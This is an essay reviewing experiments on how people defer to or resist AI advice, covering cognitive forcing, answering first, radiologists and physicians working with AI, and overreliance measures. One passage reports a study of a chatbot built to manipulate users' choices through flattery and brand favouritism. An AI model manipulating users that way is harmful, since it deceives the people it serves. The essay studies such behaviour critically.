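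Recordings of students talking support this. *Understanding Clicker Discussions* analysed 83 group discussions in a developmental biology class and found that most included reasoning backed by evidence. Explaining may also help the person who does it. *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?* (Perez et al., 2010) cites earlier studies in which students who gave explanations learned more than those who received them.

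But some of the groups in the recordings exchanged ideas and still missed the right answer, and discussion can lead people to abandon a right answer they already had. Across all the questions in the Colorado study, 8% of students who were right at first changed to a wrong answer. On the hardest architecture questions, 30% did. A student who can't quite put her reasons for a right answer into words is easily talked out of it, and more students are in that position on hard questions.

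A confident classmate can sway a student without a good argument. Tullis and Goldstone (2020) discuss the possibility that students in peer instruction just adopt the answer of whoever is more confident. They note that this would often work, because confident people are more likely to be right. It fails when the confident person is wrong, and the American Society for Cell Biology warns in its guide to the research that students who already feel unsure of themselves may be particularly likely to end up with a wrong answer after discussion.

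Marks seem to make this worse. A study in ASCB's *Instructional Interactions* compared a term in which clicker answers counted heavily towards grades with one in which they counted for little. When the stakes were high, one partner tended to dominate the conversation, and partners gave different final answers only 8% of the time, compared with 17% when the stakes were low. Partners who agreed may have convinced each other, but it is hard to see why higher stakes alone would make students' reasons more persuasive. It seems more likely that students who needed the right answer went along with whichever partner they thought had it.

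People also conform to a group when nobody has offered a reason. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing several people, who were secretly working with the experimenter, give the same wrong answer. Some participants gave that answer too, even though they could see that it was wrong.

Perez and colleagues looked for something similar in eight sections of a biology course, with 629 students. Everyone voted on a question, discussed it and voted again. For half the questions in each section, students saw a bar graph of the class's first votes before the discussion. They report that seeing the graph made students 30% more likely to switch to the most common answer. The raw counts suggest a larger effect. Of the students who had first chosen a less common answer, 33% switched to the most common one without the graph and 49% with it.

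This probably raised their scores, because the most common answer was right on 14 of the 15 questions. On the other question, the graph seems to have led students to switch from the right answer to the popular wrong one, but this involved only five students. Perez and colleagues point out that the graph may have prompted some students to look for a flaw in their own reasoning. Without a matched question, they couldn't separate those students from the ones who adopted the most common answer because it was popular. *Insights From the Science of Learning* mentions a smaller study in chemistry that found no such bias.

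### From a classmate to an AI

In the Colorado course, about half the students were wrong when they started talking, so anyone whose answer differed from a neighbour's had good reason to ask for an explanation before switching. A student using an AI that is right 95% of the time has much less reason to ask. Peer discussion encourages a habit of checking, but students may lose it when checking so rarely finds an error.

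Students can also find the weak point in a classmate's answer more easily than in a chatbot's. Two classmates have heard the same lecture and know about as much as each other, so neither can settle the question by authority. A classmate who has guessed will often hesitate or run out of reasons, which warns the other not to rely on the answer. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and can keep giving reasons if the student asks for more.

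The bar graph is more like an AI's output than a neighbour is, because it points to an answer that is usually right but that nobody has yet defended. All the students who saw it had already recorded an answer, yet about half of those in the minority switched to the popular one. This suggests that recording an answer first does not, by itself, protect much against deference.

A teacher's explanation is another useful comparison, since teachers are fluent and usually right. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, a follow-up by the Colorado group, compared three ways of preparing students for a matched question. Among 150 students in a genetics course for biology majors, discussion alone and the teacher's explanation alone produced similar gains, and discussion followed by explanation produced much larger ones. This is encouraging for teachers who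 want students to talk before they consult an AI, but no group heard the explanation first and discussed it afterwards, so the benefit may have come from having both, or from the extra time. Students spent nearly five minutes on the combination, about three on discussion alone and two on the explanation alone. The teachers were trying to give correct explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether students who had talked first would catch a wrong one.

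Researchers could also use matched questions to study deference to AI. A student who got 32.5 seconds with a chatbot's help would then answer the two-core version without the chatbot. A student who had only copied the number would be stuck, even though the chatbot's answer was right.

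## Choosing a meal substitute before or after seeing the AI's suggestion

In *To Trust or to Think*, the most cited experiment on people who may be copying from an AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to lower the carbohydrates in meals. The workers mostly had advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, and the experiment tested three ways of making them think before they took the advice.

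### An idea from medicine

Cognitive forcing comes from work on diagnostic error. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need, but they settle on an early impression or put the facts together badly. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about forcing strategies as a remedy in 2003. Teaching doctors about common biases relies on them remembering the lesson when they see patients. Cognitive forcing instead interrupts the decision with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture on an X-ray might have to check for another before moving on. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that such interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

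They suspected that people who use AI advice have a similar problem. Many AI systems explain their suggestions so that users can spot bad reasoning, but reading every explanation is hard work. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general view of how good it is. An explanation can then make this problem worse, because people take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

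In the clinic, though, the time-out is meant to make a doctor doubt her own hasty answer, whereas with AI, a person's own first answer is supposed to protect against the machine's hasty one. The medical evidence therefore supports slowing down, but it provides no particular reason to trust one's first answer.

### The task and the three designs

Each participant saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

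For example, if the plate held salmon, rice and green beans, the AI would, when it was right, suggest replacing the rice and list four substitutes, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. When it was wrong, it would fail to recognise the rice and suggest replacing something else, such as the beans. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing.

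Buçinca and colleagues tested three forced designs:

- **Answer first.** Participants chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** Participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **On demand.** Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Buçinca and colleagues compared these designs with a no-AI condition and two ordinary designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Participants answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, each block with a different design, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each batch of recruits earned a $3 bonus. The researchers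 excluded 49 of the original 260 recruits for repeatedly removing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forced designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong:** right ingredient identified | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI wrong:** AI's ingredient chosen | – | 64% | 48% |
| **AI wrong:** whole answer right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **AI wrong:** AI's whole answer chosen | – | 30% | 26% |
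| **All questions:** right ingredient identified | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **All questions:** whole answer right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, a statistically significant drop. Overreliance on the whole answer fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. The ingredient measure is probably better because the AI's mistake was always about the ingredient. Someone who removed the beans on the AI's advice but chose a different substitute had still accepted the AI's error, yet would not count as overrelying on the whole answer.

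With or without forcing, participants chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested in about a quarter of answers. So when forcing stopped them from choosing the AI's wrong ingredient, they nearly always found the right one. They were therefore not rejecting suggestions at random, and this is better evidence of checking than a fall in overreliance alone would be.

But they still did much worse than people who had no AI, who identified the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions. Ordinary AI advice lowered that figure by 41 percentage points, and forcing restored 19 of them. A company that added a forced delay to its AI tool and stopped worrying about overreliance would be overlooking more than half of the harm.

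Forcing didn't significantly improve performance across all the questions either. Participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with ordinary advice. Both scores were well below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the AI's ingredient every time.

If forcing helped when the AI was wrong and made no difference overall, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues write in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions. Buçinca and colleagues' tables don't give separate results for the questions the AI got right, but these made up three quarters of the total. The rounded averages in the tables therefore imply that participants identified the right ingredient on roughly 72% of them with ordinary advice and 67% with forcing.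 A loss of about five points on three quarters of the questions nearly cancels a gain of 19 points on the other quarter.

### Did answering first make the difference?

The 27% and 48% in the table are averages over all three forced designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so a 30-second wait or a button may have worked as well as answering before seeing the AI's suggestion. People who cite the experiment as evidence that users should answer first are claiming more than it found.

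The study also didn't show that the three designs work equally well. Judging from the number of answers in the analysis, each design had only about 44 blocks of questions, with three wrong suggestions in each block, so the study could easily have missed a fairly large advantage for one design.

Answering first may not have given participants much protection. If the answer-first group matched the no-AI group's 49% on its first attempt and ended up at the forced designs' average of 27%, participants abandoned at least 22 of every 49 right answers after seeing a wrong suggestion. Or they may have put little effort into the first answer because they knew that help was coming. The first answers would settle this, but Buçinca and colleagues report only the final ones. Under either explanation, a teacher who asks students to jot something down before they open a chatbot might do little to protect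 them from its mistakes.

People weren't asked to give reasons or talk to anyone in any of the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing out an argument or discussing it would have protected them better.

### Who benefited, and who minded

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It is a fairly stable trait, and people who score high on it tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mostly help people who already liked to think, so they measured the trait with four questions and split their participants at the median.

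| When the AI was wrong | High scorers: ordinary | High scorers: forced | Low scorers: ordinary | Low scorers: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient identified | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Whole answer right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefited high scorers more. All three changes were significant for high scorers, but only the first was significant for low scorers. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient. They also tested each group separately and didn't report whether the two improvements differed. A change can easily be significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are the same. The inequality they worried about is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

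The last row also suggests that people who enjoy thinking don't always resist AI more than others do. With ordinary advice, high scorers chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often than low scorers did. Low scorers overrelied less but were no more accurate, because they more often chose a wrong ingredient the AI hadn't suggested.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, found the opposite pattern. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to aliens by solving logic puzzles under time pressure. Those who overrelied most scored significantly lower on need for cognition and reported putting in less effort. Earlier work with a similar task had found only a marginal link.

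Personality questionnaires predict overreliance poorly. Swaroop and colleagues predicted it much better by planting wrong suggestions. After two of these "probe questions", they could tell with over 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the half of participants who overrelied more. They suspect that overreliance depends partly on the task and even the day, so an employer or teacher would have to measure it each time. When they adapted the AI's help to each person, for example by withholding uncertain suggestions from people who overrelied, those people became more accurate. The others did about equally well whatever help they got.

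The averages in *To Trust or to Think* only weakly support its well-known claim that people least like the designs that help them most. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with ordinary advice and 3.62 with forcing, and their trust in it at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but no more difficult, and preferred them to having no AI.

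The claim rests mainly on a correlation: participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. That would probably happen even if all the designs were equally pleasant, since people who trust an AI tend to follow it. The clearest sign of dislike was that participants with a high need for cognition, who seemed to gain most from forcing, trusted and liked the forced designs significantly less than the ordinary ones. Low scorers showed no such difference. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says that participants disliked the interventions. The article also quotes a prediction that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate such friction but that ordinary users will abandon systems that impose it.

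### Predicting first in court and loan decisions

Buçinca and colleagues based part of their case for answering first on *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019). This earlier experiment isolated the effect of answering first by comparing a group that saw an algorithm's prediction straight away with a group that made its own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and predicted again. Online, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss court, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases.

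The group that predicted first scored best in both settings, though no group had much room to outscore the others. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error, so always answering 50% would earn 0.75. In the court cases, participants averaged 0.768 and the algorithm scored 0.803. About a third of the defendants had broken the terms of their release, so answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, which is higher than the participants' average.

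Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the algorithm more when it was more accurate. People did not do so in any condition, including the one where they predicted first. This matters more for deference than the scores do, because a person who gives the algorithm the same weight whether it is right or wrong hasn't learned when to believe it, even if thinking first improves their average result.

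A second experiment on defendants found even less evidence that the order matters. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had some participants judge the risk of re-arrest with the algorithm's recommendation in front of them. Others made a judgment before seeing the recommendation and then revised it. The two groups showed no clear differences in accuracy or in the rates of false alarms and missed cases.

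*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses their data and reaches a more interesting conclusion. Like Schoeffer and colleagues' example of ten decisions, it distinguishes how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. It calls the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom reliance loss, and the cost of following it in the wrong cases discrimination loss:

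reliance loss = best possible score − best score possible at the person's own rate of following

discrimination loss = best score possible at the person's own rate of following − actual score

The published measures also divide both losses by the same quantity to put them on a common scale. Participants who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the algorithm at closer to the right rate. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at telling when to follow it. The two effects roughly offset each other, which could explain why Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy.

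The same reanalysis suggests that poor discrimination between good and bad advice is often a bigger problem than following the AI too often. In another experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it too often, but this hurt their performance little compared with following it on the wrong questions. A think-first routine that only makes people more independent would do little to help them choose when to follow the AI.

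This seems to conflict with the meal experiment, where people who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient usually found the right one. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Anyone who looks at the photograph again can see the rice, but nobody can tell from a defendant's age and criminal record that the algorithm is wrong about what will happen next year. Thinking first may help people catch an error only if they can see it when they look for it.

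### Where forcing did not help

A more recent failure fits that explanation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of the designs reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. If an AI overstates the danger posed by one group of patients, each recommendation may still look reasonable on its own, so a person could think hard about every patient and not notice the bias.

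Changing the form of the advice has worked better against this kind of bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged something about the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. Participants didn't have to answer before seeing the flags, but they still had to reason from the flag to a decision. The experiment didn't include forcing, so it can't show which approach works better in the same task.

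Chatbots produce text that people can edit, which makes partial deference easier. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote customer-support answers based on a reference document, with suggested text from a language model that sometimes included invented information. The study's three forcing designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the invented material. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. For example, someone might write that the company pays for home internet and then paste in a sentence saying that it doesn't.

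Participants had the document and could have checked for errors, so invisible errors probably don't explain this result. With only 34 people, the study might have missed a real benefit. Still, a text box lets people keep both their own answer and the AI's, while a multiple-choice task makes them choose. The Michigan students who made their hints worse after seeing GPT-4's could also have kept both.

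Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in conversations with a chatbot that tried to steer people's choices, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second program warned users when it detected manipulation. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with warnings at the time of the manipulation. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, not significantly different from either other figure. There was no sign that the written response helped, but with 150 people spread over five conditions, the experiment doesn't show that it did harm.

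A gentler form of forcing shows people only part of the AI's explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

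That doesn't fit well with the idea that people need to be made to work harder. It fits better with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. Across five studies with 731 participants, they found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A path drawn in full on a map is quick to check, but someone given half a path still has to do most of the work. Forcing makes people spend effort before they can accept an answer, but on its own it doesn't make a wrong answer easier to spot.

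## Veterinary radiologists who recorded findings before seeing the AI's

If thinking first helps only people who can see an error when they look for it, experts should benefit most. A radiologist who has already searched an X-ray for fluid around the lungs ought to notice when an AI reports fluid that isn't there. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for the pet healthcare company Mars. Fogliato had also led the experiment on defendants in which the order made no clear difference, but those participants were laypeople making predictions they couldn't check.

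Each radiologist looked at one X-ray from each of 40 dogs and considered the same 33 possible findings for each. For every finding, they estimated how likely it was to be present, answered yes or no, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion if they met the case at work. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle appeared beside the finding's name if the score was 60% or more.

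Eleven radiologists used a one-step workflow, in which they saw the AI's scores and triangles from the start. Eight used a two-step workflow. For each dog, they gave their answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's scores and triangles, and could then change any of their answers. Median experience was nine years in both groups.

Fogliato and colleagues already had readings of the same X-rays by panels of 10 to 13 radiologists, and they counted a finding as present if at least half the panel had reported it. They chose X-rays on which the panels had disagreed, because an AI can influence people more on hard cases. Being "right" in this experiment therefore often means agreeing with the majority of a divided panel.

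By that standard, only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who left every answer at the default "no" would have scored 93%. This makes overall accuracy a poor measure. The AI was right on 94% of findings, the one-step group on 91% and the two-step group on 90%. The red triangles were right only about half the time.

### The jump at 60%

An expert and an AI looking at the same X-ray will often agree without either influencing the other. To isolate the AI's influence, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings that the AI scored on either side of the 60% line. A finding scored at 59% should look much like one scored at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. If radiologists report many more findings just above the line than just below it, the triangle is probably influencing them.

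The estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped by 0.24 at the line in the one-step group and by 0.11 in the two-step group. The raw figures show the same pattern.

| AI's confidence in the finding | One-step group reported it | Two-step group reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

The two-step group's jump is surprising because they answered before any triangle appeared and almost never changed their answers afterwards. Most of their jump probably occurred because the findings just above the line happened to be easier to see than those just below it. Both groups judged the same X-rays, so the difference between their jumps, 0.13, is a better estimate than 0.24 of the extra influence of showing the triangles early.

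Across all the findings with triangles, the one-step group reported 71% and the two-step group 65%. The gap was much larger for findings that don't need immediate care (76% against 65%) than for those that do (67% against 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the findings that need immediate care. They made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it is tentative. If it holds, the two-step workflow would do less to prevent anchoring on those findings than on less urgent ones.

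### Less agreement with right and wrong advice

The two-step group might have resisted the AI's mistakes specifically, or resisted the AI whether or not it was right. To find out which, Fogliato and colleagues looked at the findings on which radiologists usually disagree least, where the panel's verdict is most reliable. In a yes/no task, overreliance and underreliance rates follow directly from accuracy.

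| Findings with the most reliable verdicts | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Overreliance | 38% | 34% |
| Underreliance | 4% | 6% |

The two-step group agreed with the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Overreliance (agreeing when the AI was wrong) fell by four points, and underreliance (disagreeing when it was right) rose by two. But the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. If its accuracy on these findings was about 94%, as it was overall, a rise in underreliance of a quarter of a point would have been enough to cancel the fall in overreliance.

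With so few radiologists, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The figures are better evidence that recording findings first did not help much than that it did harm.

When the AI was right, the two-step group's extra errors were false alarms, in which radiologists kept a finding they had reported even though the AI correctly gave it no triangle. They missed slightly fewer of the findings that the AI correctly flagged (8%, compared with 11% in the one-step group). The absence of a triangle may be easier to overlook than a red triangle.

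### Seventy changes in 10,560 assessments

The two-step group made 10,560 assessments and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's. They added 47 findings that the AI had flagged and removed 18 that it hadn't flagged. They changed their first answer about 5% of the time when it differed from the AI's.

That figure makes recording first look more effective than it was, because the one-step group didn't simply adopt the AI's answers either. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 9% of findings, compared with 11% in the two-step group. If the two groups would have read the X-rays alike without an AI, seeing its output from the start removed roughly a fifth of the disagreements, and seeing it after recording their findings removed about a twentieth. Radiologists in both groups mostly kept to their own views, but they were more open to the AI's if they hadn't yet recorded their own.

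The question about a colleague's opinion comes closest to measuring whether disagreement with the AI prompts people to check. Recording findings first seems to have made that less likely. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, the one-step group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the two-step group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When a radiologist and the AI agreed that a finding was present, the one-step group wanted a second opinion less often than the two-step group (1% versus 3%). The one-step group seem to have relied more on the AI's output to decide which findings to doubt. These percentages are based on few cases, since radiologists wanted a second opinion on only about 1% of findings and some never wanted one.

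Recording findings first did not take longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray. The two-step group often spent little of that time on the AI's output. Its radiologists called the AI useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the one-step group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work.

All this suggests that radiologists treated a question as settled once they had recorded an answer, although recording it was meant to encourage further thought. By the time the AI's triangles appeared, radiologists in the two-step group had finished assessing that dog, so taking the AI seriously meant going back to a completed task. Fogliato and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of returning to a task after an interruption. Reconsidering may also have been harder here than in the calorie studies, where students had a single number to revisit instead of a whole list.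 Radiologists might reconsider more if the workflow revealed the AI's score after each finding instead of after all 33.

The radiologists also didn't have to give reasons; they only moved sliders and clicked buttons. Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's output immediately and asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with it on a critical finding. This would record some of their reasoning, but it would also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, so it seems a poor way to discourage deference.

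The statistical evidence is weaker than it would be if the same number of assessments had come from more than 19 people. Fogliato and colleagues also set their significance level at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, and their tests of agreement counted only differences in the direction they expected. Neither the gap in overall agreement with the AI (91% against 89%, p = 0.04) nor the gap on flagged findings (p = 0.07) would be significant in a two-sided test at the usual level. The difference between the jumps at 60% was clearer (p < 0.01). The radiologists also had only one image per dog and no medical histories, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

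### Prostate scans in two rounds

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists who treat people were similarly reluctant to change their minds. Eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first round, they diagnosed each of 75 cases, saw the AI's diagnosis and then finalised their own. Biopsies had established which patients had significant cancer, so the correct diagnoses are more certain here than in the study of dogs.

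The radiologists' first answer differed from the AI's in 181 of their 600 diagnoses. They switched in only 37 of these, or 20%.

| After disagreeing with the AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 8 |
| Kept their first answer | 80 | 64 |

The radiologists could tell to some extent when to switch, changing their answer in 27% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 11% of those where it was wrong. But by keeping their own answers in the other disagreements, they missed 80 corrections and avoided 64 mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 63% before they saw the AI's answer to 66% afterwards, while the AI alone scored 69%.

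In the second round, the radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Their final diagnoses matched it 78.4% of the time, up from 75.5% in the first round. Chen and colleagues say that seeing the AI's diagnosis in advance nudged people to follow it more. But the rise was small, and several other things also changed between the rounds.

Before the second round, each radiologist saw a page comparing their own accuracy with the AI's, and had to answer a question to show they had read it. By then, at least 30 days had passed and everyone had practised on the first round's cases. Only 50 of the second round's 100 cases came from the first. The AI was also more accurate on the second set (76% compared with 69%), and competent radiologists will agree more often with an AI that is right more often. Any of these changes could account for a rise of three percentage points.

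The 50 shared cases allow a fairer comparison. The radiologists were right on 65.7% of them when they diagnosed first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's answer from the start, which is not a significant difference. Their median time per case fell from 145 seconds in the first round to 116 in the second, though practice may explain some of that. The feedback doesn't seem to have raised their opinion of the AI, since they rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second.

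Diagnosing first may help a group even when it does little for its individual members. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers. In the first round, the vote was right on 55 of 75 cases, compared with 52 for the AI alone. In the second, it was right on 75 of 100, compared with the AI's 76. People who form a view before seeing the AI's answer may make more varied mistakes, which a vote can cancel out. Breast screening services that use two independent readers rely on a similar idea. But the first-round advantage was only three cases, and only one on the 50 shared cases. The radiologists also never talked to each other, so the vote tests the value of separate opinions, not of discussion.

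### Too little weight without a first answer

Experts can underuse an AI even if nobody asks them to answer first. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average.

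Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of information:

log odds after seeing the AI's prediction = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from own reading

The odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A person who combined two independent sources correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

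Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI then gives a prediction that is eight times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the probability should rise to 67%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 34%.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who suspects a problem because of a faint shadow may become more suspicious when the AI gives a probability of 40%, even if the AI's prediction rests on the same shadow. In the model, this double counting can make the AI harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight only makes it less helpful, as long as people weigh their own reading correctly. Double counting would explain why AI predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when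 the AI was confident that a condition was absent but made them worse when it was unsure. Recording a first answer wouldn't obviously prevent this mistake, since both opinions would still come from the same image.

Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They didn't test timing, although people cite the study in arguments about whether experts should see AI output early or late. In the largest of their three designs, 159 radiologists each saw a given patient only once, with or without the AI. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings.

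The third design looks most like a two-step workflow. In it, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then read them again with it. But no group in this design had the AI on the first reading. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the design can't separate the effect of seeing the AI's prediction from the effect of reading an X-ray twice.

The study gives indirect evidence about timing. About 70% of the assessments behind the estimated weights came from the second design, in which the AI's prediction appeared together with the X-ray, so the radiologists' reluctance to use the AI can't be mainly due to having just committed to an answer. A hospital that dropped a two-step workflow to eliminate underreliance would probably still have much of it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, at least until radiologists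 get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

Experts also often overrule AI at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists rejected 30% of the pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) that an AI detected in its first year of use. They accepted its negative results more readily. Some of those rejections must have been correct, so the 30% figure doesn't measure underreliance. It also doesn't show whether the radiologists had made up their minds before seeing the AI's result.

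### When people do move after a first answer

People sometimes change their answers after seeing an AI's, even if they recorded their own first. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for problems in X-rays of arms and hands. They answered first, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used and, later, its diagnosis. The feedback improved their accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray did show a problem. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so being willing to change an answer was risky. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's output without answering first.

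*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to the veterinary experiment. Physicians who worked in sequence with an AI agent, building on their own hypotheses, agreed with it more than physicians who used it alongside their own reasoning. Only 11 physicians took part. All five in the sequential group were specialists, while three of the six in the other group were residents, so the groups differed in seniority as well as workflow. The kind of AI may matter too. A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw only a percentage and a red triangle, which gave them little reason to reconsider a case they had just finished.

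## Physicians and a language model: which should diagnose first?

The veterinary radiologists did not have to explain their findings, and the AI did not see what they had recorded. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had physicians write out their reasoning and consult a language model. The trial is interesting partly because of what happened when the physicians showed the model what they had written.

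Nearly all of the 70 physicians worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six case descriptions based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from marked it out of 19, with four points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

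The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions, and it offered five diagnoses and seven next steps per case. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's analysis and then wrote their own answers. In the physician-first group, they wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It gave its own analysis and a synthesis that listed agreements and disagreements and commented on each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. The synthesis was optional for the AI-first group.

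### Scores in the two orders

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician-first group, before consulting the AI | 75% |
| Physician-first group, after consulting the AI | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did with conventional resources. The 75% score with conventional resources comes from the physician-first group's own first drafts. Nobody reviewed a case a second time without the AI, so some of the rise to 82% may come from rereading. Rereading probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because in eight cases physicians went from no points to full marks on the final diagnosis and next steps.

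The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of physicians going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate advantage to seeing the AI's analysis first, but with only a small advantage to physicians going first.

Everett and colleagues report an average score of 87% for the AI alone in their results section. Their discussion gives a median of 89.5%, and the 90% in their abstract is presumably that median rounded up. All three figures come from 30 of the AI's answers in the AI-first group. None of the comparisons shows physicians with the AI beating the AI alone.

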